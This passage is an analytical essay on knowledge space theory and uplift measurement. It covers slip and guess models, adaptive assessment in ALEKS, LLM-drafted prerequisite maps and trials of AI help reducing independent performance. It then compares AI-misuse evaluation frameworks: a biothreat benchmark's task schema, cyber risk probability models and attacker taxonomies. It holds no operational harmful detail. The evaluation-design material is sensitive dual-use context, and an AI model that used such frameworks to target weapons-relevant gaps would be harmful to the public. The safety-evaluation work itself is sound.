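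Alternative routes also make it harder to say what a person is missing. Someone in {a, c} is now ready to learn either b or e, and either one would lead on to d. Suppose a study found that a tutor had helped such people reach d by teaching them to multiply. This would not show that they needed multiplication to get there, because the chart would have worked as well. A map that omitted the chart route would wrongly show multiplication as necessary.

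### Slips and lucky guesses

People sometimes get a problem wrong although they know how to solve it, and sometimes guess correctly. An examiner sees only the pattern of right and wrong answers and has to infer the state behind it. The most common statistical model for this is the basic local independence model, which has three ingredients:

- *π*(*K*), the share of the population in each state *K*
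- a slip rate for each item, the probability that someone who has mastered it answers wrongly
- a guess rate for each item, the probability that someone who has not mastered it answers correctly

For each item, the slip rate and the guess rate should add up to less than 1. Otherwise, people who have mastered the item would be no more likely to answer it correctly than people who have not.

The probability of an answer pattern *R* is a sum over all the states:

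*P*(*R*) = sum of *π*(*K*) × *P*(*R* given *K*)

"Local independence" means that, for a given knowledge state *K*, the answers do not influence one another, so *P*(*R* given *K*) is a product with one factor for each item.

Suppose a student gets b and c right but a and d wrong. The pattern {b, c} is not a possible state, so at least one answer must be a slip or a guess. Let every slip rate be 10% and every guess rate 5%, and let the six states be equally common. For a student in {a, b, c}, the pattern requires a slip on a, correct answers to b and c without any luck, and no lucky guess on d:

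*P*(*R* given {a, b, c}) = 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.077

The table does the same for every state. The last column applies Bayes' rule by dividing each state's contribution to the sum by the total.

| State | a wrong | b right | c right | d wrong | Probability of the pattern | Probability of the state, given the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0023 | 2.3% |
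| {a} | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0002 | 0.2% |
| {a, b} | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0043 | 4.4% |
| {a, c} | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.0043 | 4.4% |
| {a, b, c} | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.0770 | 80.1% |
| {a, b, c, d} | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0081 | 8.4% |

The pattern probabilities add up to 0.096. Since each state has a share of one sixth, *P*(*R*) is 0.016, so about 1.6% of students would give these answers. The student scored 2 out of 4, but the most likely explanation by far is that they have mastered three items and slipped on the easiest.

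*Reliability measures in knowledge structure theory* (de Chiusole, Spoto and colleagues, 2025) defines the accuracy rate of such an inference as the probability that the most likely state is the person's true one. With one question on each of the four items and the rates above, the accuracy rate is 83%. Taking the answers at face value would identify the right state only 73% of the time. The map does better because it rules out combinations that cannot occur, but roughly one person in six would still be assigned the wrong state.

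That calculation takes the slip and guess rates as known. In practice researchers have to estimate them, and for some items the answers alone don't contain enough information to do so, as Stefanutti, de Chiusole and colleagues (2020) explain in *Extending the Basic Local Independence Model to Polytomous Data*. In the arithmetic example, this is true of the guess rate for a and the slip rate for d.

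To see why, suppose 15 of 30 students who have not mastered b, c or d answer question a correctly. If nobody slipped, 15 of them may know how to add and nobody guessed, or only ten may know how to add and five of the other 20 guessed correctly. The answers would be the same either way. Similarly, a student who has mastered everything and slips on d gives the same answers as one who has not yet learned d.

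This uncertainty about d is more troubling, because the last item on a map is often the most important. Researchers can reduce it through their choice of questions. Doignon and Falmagne advise against multiple choice, since lucky guesses are rare when people must produce their own answers. Asking the same item twice also helps, because someone who gets it right once and wrong once has probably slipped.

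### Finding a person's state, question by question

Nobody would want to answer questions on hundreds of items. An adaptive assessment avoids this by choosing each question in the light of the previous answers. The version that Doignon and Falmagne describe repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with a probability for each state, taken from past data or set equal for all states.
2. For each item, add up the probabilities of the states that contain it. Choose the item whose total is nearest to 50%, since that answer will be the most informative.
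3. Ask an instance of the item, and raise or lower the probability of each state according to the answer.
4. Stop when one state is probable enough. Otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose the student's true state is {a, b}. The slip and guess rates are the same as before, and the assessment stops when the probability of any one state reaches 95%.

| State | Start | b right | c wrong | c wrong again | b right again |
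|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 16.7% | 1.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| {a} | 16.7% | 1.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| {a, b} | 16.7% | 31.6% | 75.3% | 88.2% | 97.2% |
| {a, c} | 16.7% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% | <0.1% |
| {a, b, c} | 16.7% | 31.6% | 7.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| {a, b, c, d} | 16.7% | 31.6% | 7.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

At the start, five of the six states contain a and only one contains d, so the answer to either is probably easy to predict. Items b and c each appear in three states, so the program chooses between them at random and picks b. The student answers correctly, and the probability that they have mastered c is now 65%. This is closer to 50% than for any other item, so the program asks about c next. The student answers incorrectly, but this could be a slip, so the program asks another question on c and then returns to b.

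The student never sees a question on a or d. A correct answer on b is strong evidence that the student can add, and two wrong answers on c make it very unlikely that they have mastered d. After four questions, the probabilities of mastery are 99.7% for a and 1.1% for d.

The 97.2% figure assumes that the two wrong answers on c are independent evidence. If the student can add fractions but misunderstood the layout of both questions, the second mistake adds almost no evidence and the figure is too high. More questions of the same kind would not fix this, but a differently worded one might.

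Without slips or guesses, two or three questions would always be enough here. Larger domains need many more. Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues (2021), in *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory*, describe a mathematics placement test with 314 items and about 10²³ possible states, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁹⁴ subsets of those items. Even if every answer eliminated half of the remaining states, identifying a person's state could take 77 questions.

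No computer can list that many states between one question and the next either, so ALEKS divides the items into groups, assesses the groups in parallel and uses every answer to update all of them. According to Doignon and Falmagne, its assessments take about 25 to 35 questions. The result is an estimate of the person's state. In simulations by de Chiusole and colleagues, when the estimated state differed from the true one, it was usually close. An error on one item in 300 matters little for placing a student in a course, but it could matter a lot if that item was the one under study.

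Falmagne and colleagues also describe a simpler procedure that doesn't track probabilities. It rules out every state that contradicts an answer until only one is left. It then keeps asking questions that separate this state from its neighbours, which differ from it by one item, and moves to a neighbour if an answer fits that neighbour instead, so it can recover from an early slip. Preliminary simulations suggested that this procedure might be as efficient as the more elaborate one.

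### Skills behind the items

A knowledge state lists the problems (called items) a person can solve but doesn't explain why they can solve them. Falmagne and colleagues deliberately kept psychological claims out of the basic theory, but they also sketched an extension that separates observable items from underlying skills. In this extension, each item has one or more competencies, which are sets of skills sufficient to solve it. A person's knowledge state then consists of every item for which they have all the skills in at least one competency.

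For the original four arithmetic items, the skills might be:

- skill 1: adding whole numbers
- skill 2: knowing the multiplication tables
- skill 3: understanding what the two numbers in a fraction mean
- skill 4: rewriting fractions over a common denominator

Item a needs only skill 1, b needs skills 1 and 2, c needs skills 1 and 3, and d needs all four. The 16 possible combinations of skills produce the same six knowledge states as before, so several combinations lead to the same state.

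Suppose Ana has skills 1 and 2, while Ben has skills 1, 2 and 4, because he has memorised the procedure for common denominators without understanding fractions. Both are in state {a, b} and would give the same answers apart from slips and guesses. If a tutor teaches them both what a fraction means, Ana gains item c, but Ben gains c and d. A before-and-after test would show twice as much progress for Ben, even though the tutor taught them the same skill.

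A finer set of items could tell them apart beforehand. For example, Ben could answer a question that asks only for 1/2 written in sixths, and Ana could not. Falmagne and colleagues similarly argue that enough well-chosen problems could identify any error as precisely as an examiner wished, in reply to the complaint that right-or-wrong answers are too crude to diagnose errors. That seems right in principle, but every added problem lengthens the test and enlarges the map that somebody has to check.

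The extension handles alternative routes by giving an item more than one competency. Adding slip and guess rates produces the competence-based local independence model. Stefanutti and colleagues note that this model is equivalent to one from cognitive diagnostic modeling, a separate tradition that describes people by the attributes they have instead of the items they can solve. Researchers studying underlying skills can therefore draw on both literatures.

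Skills in these models can include more than book knowledge. Stefanutti and Albert's *Skill Assessment in Problem Solving* defines a skill as the ability to perform a given sequence of operations. But someone still has to decide what the skills are and which items need them, and people's answers may fit several different lists of skills equally well, as Ana and Ben's do.

### What the theory assumes

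Closure under union is convenient, but it can fail. Suppose one problem needs skills 1 and 2, another needs skills 3 and 4, and a third needs skills 1 and 3. Anyone who can solve the first two problems has all four skills and can therefore solve the third. The state containing only the first two problems is impossible, even though a person can master either one alone. Falmagne and colleagues give another example, of two world-class mathematicians in different fields. One person is very unlikely to know everything that both of them know.

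They accept that a knowledge space may contain such fictitious states. A few do little harm, because the aim is to have a state for every real person, and an unused state only makes the assessment a little slower. They would drop the condition if there were many such states. Leaving out a state that real people are in would be worse, since the assessment could never place those people correctly.

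Learning consistency is also an idealisation. It implies that knowing more never hinders learning something new, but a fast two-finger typist may find touch typing harder to learn than a beginner would.

The basic local independence model makes further assumptions about answers, and *The BLIM, the DINA, and their polytomous extensions* (2025) describes local independence as the most important of them. Answers in the arithmetic example would violate this assumption if a student copied two of them from the same neighbour or ran out of time near the end of the test. The model also assumes that everyone who has not mastered an item has the same chance of guessing it correctly, but someone who knows b and c may be more likely to guess d than someone who cannot add.

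In the basic theory, every answer is either right or wrong. When that is too crude, Falmagne and colleagues suggest splitting an item in two, for example into solving a problem within a minute and solving it within 30 seconds. Stefanutti and colleagues give each item several levels, so that a state records the level a person has reached on each item. Their approach requires only that the levels be ordered, as they are in the ordinal scoring of Active Site's trial.

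An assessment also assumes that the person's knowledge state changes little during the test. But early questions can remind people of half-forgotten material, as the 1990 paper acknowledges, and people both learn and forget over several weeks. In *Extending the basic local independence model for the assessment of (un)learning items*, Losert, Maurer and Heller work on a version of the model for repeated tests that allows for both learning and forgetting.

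The most awkward assumption for uplift studies is that mastery means what a person can do without help. Suppose a student whose knowledge state is {a, b} answers a and b unaided, gets c wrong, and answers d correctly using a calculator that handles fractions. With the rates used above, the local independence model would assign a probability of 62% to the student having mastered all four items and slipped on c, and only 33% to the true state, {a, b}. Help from an AI model could distort an assessment in the same way, so answers that people give with that help are poor evidence of their knowledge states.

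## What classroom data show about prerequisite maps and help from AI

The arithmetic example started from a finished map of four or five items. In a real subject, someone has to work out which items depend on which, and a mistake can distort the knowledge states that researchers infer from the map. Most of the evidence on how well people build these maps comes from schools and universities, where researchers can compare a map with the answers of thousands or millions of learners.

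### Asking a teacher

Even a small subject can have thousands of possible knowledge states, so no teacher could list them. Falmagne and colleagues instead ask experienced teachers whether a student who has just failed one problem is practically certain to fail a particular second problem. A "yes" rules out every state that contains the second problem without the first.

Questions about pairs of problems cannot reveal alternative routes, so the teacher next answers questions about groups of problems. In the arithmetic example with the printed chart, students who cannot multiply may still be able to add fractions with different denominators, and so may students who cannot use the chart, but students who can do neither will fail. A teacher who correctly answers a question about each of these three cases has described both routes without having to think about knowledge states.

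Earlier answers settle many later questions. If failing *p* means failing *q*, and failing *q* means failing *r*, nobody has to ask about *p* and *r*. In one application to 24 high school algebra problems, an expert answered 196 of the 552 possible questions about pairs, which cut the number of possible states from 16.8 million to 949. Questions about groups then reduced it to 312. The expert spent about seven hours on this. A course with 300 items would have 89,700 such pairs, and even if earlier answers settled nine in ten of them, an expert would still have to answer about 9,000 questions.

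The same shortcuts spread mistakes. In the five-problem example that Falmagne and colleagues work through, a single "yes" eliminates eight of the 32 conceivable states and settles 13 other questions, so a careless "yes" could cause many errors. *A Practical Procedure to Build a Knowledge Structure* (Cosyn and Thiéry, 2000) reports that such procedures are very sensitive to an expert's mistakes, and that even a careful expert's map may differ greatly from how real learners' knowledge is organised. Falmagne and colleagues also consider it almost certain that experts will disagree when several take part, and one person's idea of "practically certain" may change from day to day.

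The usual reply is that an expert's map is only a first draft. Cosyn and Thiéry propose a procedure that catches some of the expert's careless errors and then uses many learners' assessments to correct the map. The procedure recovered the true structure in simulations, where the researchers already knew it.

### Correcting the draft with learners' answers

Falmagne and colleagues had already tried a correction of this kind on real students. Their map covered five problems, from multiplying whole numbers to a word problem about three people's ages, and had 15 possible states. They gave the problems to 497 high school students, fitted a statistical model to the answers and removed unnecessary states. The remaining nine states accounted for the answers well.

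For example, on the original map, a student might be able to solve "What is 30% of 34?" after learning to multiply either whole numbers or fractions. In the nine-state version, everyone who can solve it can also multiply whole numbers, fractions and decimals.

This pattern may only reflect the order in which the students' schools taught the topics. Researchers cannot tell from answers collected on a single occasion whether people need decimals before they can learn percentages. To find out, they would have to teach some people percentages first and see whether they learned them.

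Testing even one link in a map takes many people. Suppose a map shows multiplication as a prerequisite for adding fractions with different denominators, but one in ten people who can add such fractions used the chart and never learned to multiply. To find the error, researchers could give a multiplication problem to people who can add these fractions. With the slip and guess rates used earlier (10% and 5%), about 10% would get it wrong if the map were right, and 18.5% if the map were wrong. Even if the researchers already knew the slip rate, they would need to test roughly 130 such people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

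Uplift trials fall far short of this. Only nine of Active Site's 153 participants completed all three core tasks, so a trial of that size could provide very little evidence about what people must know before they can complete all three.

Better questions would reduce the number of people needed. If everyone did two multiplications and the researchers counted only those who got both wrong, about 40 people would be enough, provided that slips on the two questions were unrelated. Researchers can also keep the map small, or combine answers from several studies that used the same items. But all of these methods still need a reasonable number of people who have mastered the later item, and there may be very few if the task is hard.

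### Maps drafted by language models

Experts' time and learners' answers are both expensive to obtain, so researchers have begun asking language models to identify prerequisites. The models' proposals often look sensible, but most published checks compare them with experts' lists or maps rather than with what learners can do.

In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, Le and Abel (2025) asked 13 models to list the prerequisites for 3,196 skills from ESCO, a European classification of skills and occupations, given each skill's name and description. They scored the lists by how close they were in meaning to reference lists derived from ESCO, and several models came close. A high score is weak evidence that a model can map prerequisites, because the reference lists may include skills that aren't prerequisites. For supervising correctional procedures, the reference list includes staff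 management and safety protocols, which are parts of the job, but it isn't obvious that a person must master them first.

*Detecting Knowledge Gaps from Conversational AI Interactions Using Curriculum Prerequisite Graphs* (Medhat, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a map of a graduate course on AI. An instructor used GPT-4 to extract 54 topics and 47 prerequisite links from 26 lessons, and discarded any link for which the model's answer was ambiguous or ran in both directions. The researchers then counted students' questions to a teaching assistant chatbot. Topics that drew more questions tended to be those that students called difficult in a separate survey (a rank correlation of 0.49 across 28 topics). This is evidence that the list of topics was useful, but it does not test the links, because the calculation did not use them.

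*Curriculum Brain* (2026) describes a more automated system, which maps the links within each chapter of a school curriculum without a person having to start it. The software checks the links' format but not whether they are correct.

Steiner and Hochweber (2026) ran the most informative test, in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*. They used four small prerequisite maps of linear functions from Swiss secondary schools, with 23 tasks and 50 knowledge states in total. They told each of six models which tasks a student had mastered and asked it to list every task the student was ready to learn next (the outer fringe). An answer counted as correct only if it listed all of those tasks and no others.

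| What the model received | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tasks | 61.3% |
| Descriptions, with a request to work out the prerequisites first | 62.8% |
| The prerequisite map | 96.3% |
| A list of all possible knowledge states | 98.2% |

So the models, which the researchers queried in September 2026, could use a map very well but could not reliably reconstruct one. On tasks about the slope of a line, asking them to work out the prerequisites first seemed to reduce the share of exactly correct answers, from 36% to 26%. The scoring was strict, and most individual suggestions were right. When the models had only the descriptions, on average about 80% of the tasks they suggested belonged on the list, and they found 88% of the tasks that belonged there.

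Some of the disagreements may not be mistakes. Steiner and Hochweber note that certain links reflect the order in which a particular curriculum teaches the material, which a model could not know from descriptions alone. Their test involved no learners, so it cannot show whether the models or the maps were closer to the truth. In a subject without a trusted map, a researcher could not easily tell which of a model's suggestions to reject.

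### Millions of assessments in ALEKS

ALEKS provides by far the largest body of evidence. By 2020, four to five million students used it each year, and a typical course contained 300 to 600 items. The detailed figures come from Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues, who all worked for the company that runs ALEKS.

Each assessment includes an extra question on a randomly chosen item, and the student's answer does not affect the result. The researchers could therefore check the assessments by comparing what the software had inferred about an item with an answer it had not used. The table covers more than 3.1 million initial assessments from 2012 to early 2020.

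| | Sixth-Grade Math | College Algebra | College Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 162,900 | 174,073 | 2,775,432 |
| Extra questions that students answered correctly | 39% | 32% | 51% |
| – on items judged mastered | 79% | 74% | 84% |
| – on items judged not mastered | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| – on items left undecided | 43% | 43% | 45% |
| Answers the software predicted correctly | 80% | 81% | 81% |

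The separation between mastered and unmastered items is impressive for an assessment of at most 30 questions. In College Placement, the assessment reached most of its accuracy within the first ten. But 81% accuracy is less impressive for College Algebra than it looks, because always predicting a wrong answer would have been correct 68% of the time. In College Placement, where right and wrong answers were almost equally common, the same prediction would have been correct only about half the time.

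These figures also don't show that the individual links in the map are correct. One could predict many answers from only a student's general ability and the difficulty of each item. To know how much the map adds to the accuracy, one would need to compare the predictions with and without it.

After the assessment, students choose items from their outer fringe, read worked explanations and practise. ALEKS provisionally counts an item as learned once the student has answered enough practice questions correctly. Across more than 76 million attempts between 2016 and 2019, students succeeded in 81% of attempts in Sixth-Grade Math, 84% in Algebra I and 94% in College Algebra. They failed outright, by giving five wrong answers in a row, in between 1.5% and 4% of attempts. In the rest, they left the item unfinished or looked at it and never practised. The researchers suspect that the college students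 did better mainly because they were more motivated.

We would expect high success rates if students were ready for the items offered to them. If the map had left out an important prerequisite, many students would have got stuck. Of the 500 most used items in Algebra I, 14 had success rates below 60%. The map may have left out a prerequisite for some of these, or their explanations may have been poor.

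The success rates are much weaker evidence against the opposite mistake, where the map lists a prerequisite that students do not need. Students would learn the unneeded item first and then succeed just as often on the later one. Because students could choose only items from their outer fringe, these figures do not show how they would have done on items for which they were supposedly not ready.

Other researchers have studied whether students who use ALEKS do better in courses or on standardised tests. Those results help show whether the software is useful, which depends on its prerequisite map but also on its explanations, its practice questions and the time students spend on it.

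*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) tests prerequisites more directly, using a map unrelated to ALEKS. It compares New York State's mathematics standards, in which experts had linked 480 concepts, with the answers of 18,066 students to 4,118 questions. Overall, the students answered 79.6% of questions correctly. When they got a question right, they had also got 93.6% of its prerequisite questions right.

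That is clearly higher than 79.6%, so the answers follow the map to some extent. But basic questions tend to be easier, and strong students get nearly everything right, so part of the gap would appear even if no question depended on another. A stricter test would compare the prerequisites with equally easy questions from elsewhere on the map. The researchers used a language model to match questions to concepts, and when they checked 400 of its matches by hand, 79% were correct. On the checked questions alone, the figure for prerequisites was similar, at 95.0%.

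### Forgetting and half-mastered items

In the basic theory, a student has either mastered an item or not, but the ALEKS records fit this rather poorly. Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues sorted the items in College Placement by their distance from the edge of each student's estimated knowledge state. If mastery were all or nothing, the rate of correct answers should have jumped at the edge and been flat on either side. It did jump, from about 27% to 70%, but it also climbed steadily on both sides. Students almost never solved the most distant unmastered items, but they solved more than a quarter of those they were supposedly just ready to learn. Few of these correct answers can have been lucky guesses, because most ALEKS questions are not multiple choice.

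Some students may have half-learned those items. The researchers acknowledge that the map or the assessment may also have been wrong in some cases. They suggest replacing the single jump with an S-shaped curve, so that the chance of a correct answer depends on how far an item lies from the edge. Each curve would need only three to five numbers, but "ready to learn" would become a less distinct category. Someone who is ready to learn an item may already have a fair chance of getting it right, so if they succeed with AI, the AI may not have helped.

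Students also forget items they have learned in ALEKS, but less often when they have since learned material that builds on them. Across 8.4 million later test questions on learned items, the rate of correct answers dropped steeply in the first few days and settled at about 60% when nothing else in the student's knowledge state depended on the item. The rate stayed near 80% when the student knew at least four layers of material that built on the item. The researchers think that learning later material reinforces the earlier material it uses.

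ALEKS deals with forgetting by reassessing students regularly and returning forgotten items to their list. A long uplift trial could do the same, but each extra test takes participants' time and may teach them something. Without repeated tests, a knowledge state measured on the first day might poorly describe the same person eight weeks later.

### Completing a task without learning it

Even a perfect map would not show what a person can do with AI. In the baking example, the person who couldn't scale down a recipe needed to understand proportions to learn scaling. But they needed only the right quantities to bake the loaf, and an AI model can supply those. The person might bake many good loaves this way and still be unable to scale a recipe.

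The help that models give doesn't follow the order of a map either. Cui and colleagues gave the students' questions to eight language models. When students answered a question correctly, they had also answered *all* its prerequisite questions correctly 73% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 31%, although the model answered more questions correctly overall (84%). None of the eight is among today's strongest models, and this difference will shrink as models approach perfect scores. But a person who copies answers from a model that gets hard questions right and easier ones wrong will produce a pattern the map rules out, and a person who copies from a model that gets everything right will appear to have mastered the whole subject.

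One way to find out what people have learned is to take the AI away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that did this with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In each experiment, one group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the other without it. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same three problems alone.

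People with the AI solved more problems while they had it. On the last three problems, they did worse:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after practising with AI | Solved after practising without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first result exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. So they kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the other group, which probably lost many of its weakest members. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test that everyone took before the AI was available. Similar shares of the two groups then dropped out, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The 6-point gap is the better estimate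 for fractions, and it was still statistically significant (P = 0.019).

People who had practised with the AI also skipped more of the final problems, at 20% against 11% in the first experiment, 10% against 7% in the second and 8% against 1% in the third. The difference in the second could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that AI reduces persistence as well as performance. Skipping explains only part of the lower scores. Of the fraction problems they attempted, people who had practised with the AI solved about 71% in the first experiment and 79% in the second, against 83% in both for those who had practised without it.

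The skipped problems make it harder to infer a knowledge state, because a person who gives up on a problem may still know how to solve it. These adults had just shown that they could solve at least some simple fraction problems, and 15 minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have erased what they knew. More probably, they had missed some practice or become less willing to make an effort. Their pay did not depend on how many problems they solved.

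How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that asking for answers is harmful or that asking for hints is harmless. The 37 people in the AI group who said they had not used it at all solved 89%. Having an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints, even though all these groups had done about equally well on the easy test beforehand.

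The experiments were also short, and the final problems came immediately after practice, so the effect may fade within hours or build up over months. Liu and colleagues describe similar results from two trials with students that lasted longer or came closer to ordinary study. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and that a version designed to guide students partly prevented this. Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

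None of these trials measured prerequisites item by item. They show that people who perform better with AI can perform worse afterwards, so testing people only while they have the AI cannot show whether they have learned anything.

Whether that matters for misuse depends on the task. Someone who can consult a model throughout may never need to learn what it supplies, and in that case performance with AI is the right measure. Learning matters more if the person loses access, for example because a company closes the account. It also matters when the person must judge whether an answer is right, or do something by hand that a model can only describe.

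A map drawn from classroom data must therefore be read differently when people have AI, because its links show the order in which people usually learn things unaided. A person with AI must still master some of the earlier items, but the model can provide others. Classroom data alone cannot show which items are which, and the division will change as models improve.

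## Published breakdowns of tasks and actors compared with prerequisite maps

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used knowledge space theory to identify which missing knowledge an AI model supplied to people. The theory has been used on related problems. Cui and colleagues applied it to language models' own mathematics, and *Exploration Space Theory* (2026) adapts it to recommending places, treating some places as prerequisites for others. Ribeiro-Flucht and Chen's map of beginners' English grammar is closer to the subject. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) mentions it because it guides an AI tutor, which is different from measuring what the tutor added.

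Some published breakdowns of AI misuse divide a harmful project into tasks, and others divide potential attackers by what they know and own. Neither kind is meant to map knowledge, but both address part of the same problem, which is that a single score or label hides too much.

### Dividing a project into tasks

The most detailed breakdown is the Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework, which covers only bacteria. The consultancies Frontier Design Group and Nemesys Insights built it to test what AI models would tell someone planning a biological attack. Nemesys Insights also worked on Amazon's planning trial. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of such an attack into nine categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Below the tasks are 1,361 questions someone might ask while working on them,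 and below the questions are prompts, the exact words a tester gives to a model.

Ten biosecurity experts revised the upper levels and identified the tasks. They marked each task as essential or merely helpful and noted whether it applied to every route or only some. The researchers call the result a "schema" rather than a "chain" because the process often loops back and can follow different paths.

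So the framework is more flexible than a simple list of steps, but it contains little about knowledge. The published outline has one entry for acquiring knowledge and expertise. According to a note beside it, this entry needs no tasks, and it is not counted among the 27 elements. Knowledge is covered through the questions instead, because the question writers had to choose questions that were necessary for completing a task.

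The answers to those questions are a little like prerequisites, but the framework does not record whether a person must understand one answer before another. The researchers also discarded questions that people could easily answer without AI. Easy questions cannot reveal uplift, so discarding them makes sense in a test of AI models, but a prerequisite map needs them. If the arithmetic map left out adding whole numbers, a person who could only add would look the same as a person who could do no arithmetic.

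Ackerman and colleagues criticise earlier tests for ignoring differences between attackers. A small extremist group would ask more basic questions than a state weapons programme and could gain more from the answers. They therefore had eight people with little or no technical background in biology write questions alongside seven experts. But the framework has no scale of capability, and the questions people think of are only a rough sign of what they know.

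Their argument against total scores resembles the one for knowledge states. If a test has 100 questions in ten groups of ten, one model might correctly answer four questions in every group, while another correctly answers all the questions in five groups and none in the rest. The second model scores higher, 50 to 40, but which model is more dangerous depends on what the groups contain.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) cut more than 7,000 candidate prompts to 1,010, partly by checking whether a good answer would indicate uplift. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran the prompts on one model and had 15 experts rate 942 answers. The answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy but only 4.8 for completeness. About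 10% met the lower of two combined thresholds for accuracy, completeness and potential harm, and 1% met the higher one.

The researchers treat high ratings as evidence of uplift because the prompts were hard to answer with ordinary search tools. But nobody in this pilot tried to use the answers, and the novices in Zhang and colleagues' desk-based trial often scored well below the models they used.

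The pilot found no drastic differences between categories. This is weak evidence that the model helps equally across them, because the published percentages imply that two of the nine categories had only 18 and 29 answers. On one combined measure, individual categories range from 76% to 94% but the overall figure is 48%, so the category and overall figures cannot have been calculated the same way. Even a clear difference between categories would show only where the model answers well, not what a particular person was missing.

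### Attaching probabilities to the steps

Other researchers use breakdowns to estimate the chance that a whole project succeeds. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends choosing test tasks that match the steps of a pathway to harm, so that the scores together indicate whether a model could complete it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the arithmetic for cyberattacks. If an attacker needs two techniques, with success rates *p* and *q*, and either one would be enough, the model uses different formulas from when both are necessary:

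- both necessary: *p* × *q*
- either sufficient: *p* + *q* − *p* × *q*

If two independent steps have success rates of 50% and 60%, the chance of success is 30% when both are needed and 80% when either is enough. This structure resembles the AND/OR diagrams in knowledge space theory, and it handles alternative routes properly. But it links an attacker's actions rather than a person's knowledge, and the probabilities are experts' estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts also estimate how each number would change with a more capable AI model.

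Both formulas assume that success with one technique is unrelated to success with the other. Among the 100 careful and hasty bakers described earlier, 50% got the arithmetic right and 35% kneaded well. Multiplying gives 17.5%, but 25% baked a good loaf, because the careful bakers tended to do both well. For the cyber model, experts estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed at one stage after succeeding at the previous one, which reduces this problem between stages.

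The probabilities are harder to estimate in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says that success in cyberattacks rises fairly regularly with a model's capability, but calls uplift in biology "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific".

### Describing the attacker

James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, starts with the person instead of the project. (This is not the Zhang who led the desk-based trial.) The taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six attributes:

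- skill in using and modifying AI models
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisation
- equipment and other infrastructure
- money
- time

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five attributes have five each, for a total of 29 tiers. A full profile usually has one tier for each attribute, so there are 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles.

James Zhang surveyed how the safety policies of 12 AI developers describe the people they are worried about. At least three don't describe them at all. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, so two companies may seem to be measuring the same risk while having different people in mind.

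In this taxonomy, prior knowledge "determines how much of an actor's capability gap AI must bridge", which is very close to the reason for measuring a participant's knowledge state. But the taxonomy has only five tiers of knowledge, from none to mastery, whereas even a small subject can have thousands of knowledge states.

A single scale also works badly for people whose training is uneven. A person in the third tier can plan an approach, and one in the fourth can carry out the work and solve problems independently. A technician who is good at practical work but has never planned an experiment fits much of the fourth tier's description but not the third's. James Zhang allows a profile to give a range of tiers, but "second to fourth" would not show which skills the technician lacks.

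This could matter a lot if people with partial training are the main concern. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about Active Site's trial, argues that people who have some expertise but are held back by specific gaps are more worrying. Knowing a person's general level is least helpful for this group.

James Zhang suggests that an evaluation could supply the parts of a task that the imagined attacker would already understand, so that failure on those parts does not hide the AI's help with the rest. Someone would have to decide what a person in each tier knows, because the taxonomy does not list it.

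The money and time tiers draw on records of past plots and attacks, and the knowledge tiers come from published theories of expertise. James Zhang judged the finished taxonomy against 13 criteria for a good classification, but did not test whether two evaluators would place the same person in the same tier.

Other publications describe skill even more briefly. An example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, defines novices as people with no more than an undergraduate science degree and a budget of about $15,000. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, labels the presumed skill of the person making each request as low, medium or high. Both describe hypothetical people, whereas Amazon's trial at least checked which courses its participants had taken.

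*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring separately how AI affects finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure, and reporting the results for each level of expertise. Combining the breakdowns by task and by actor in this way would be much more informative than one overall figure, but it would leave few people in each group. With three levels of expertise, a trial as large as Active Site's would have only about 25 people with AI and 25 without it at each level.

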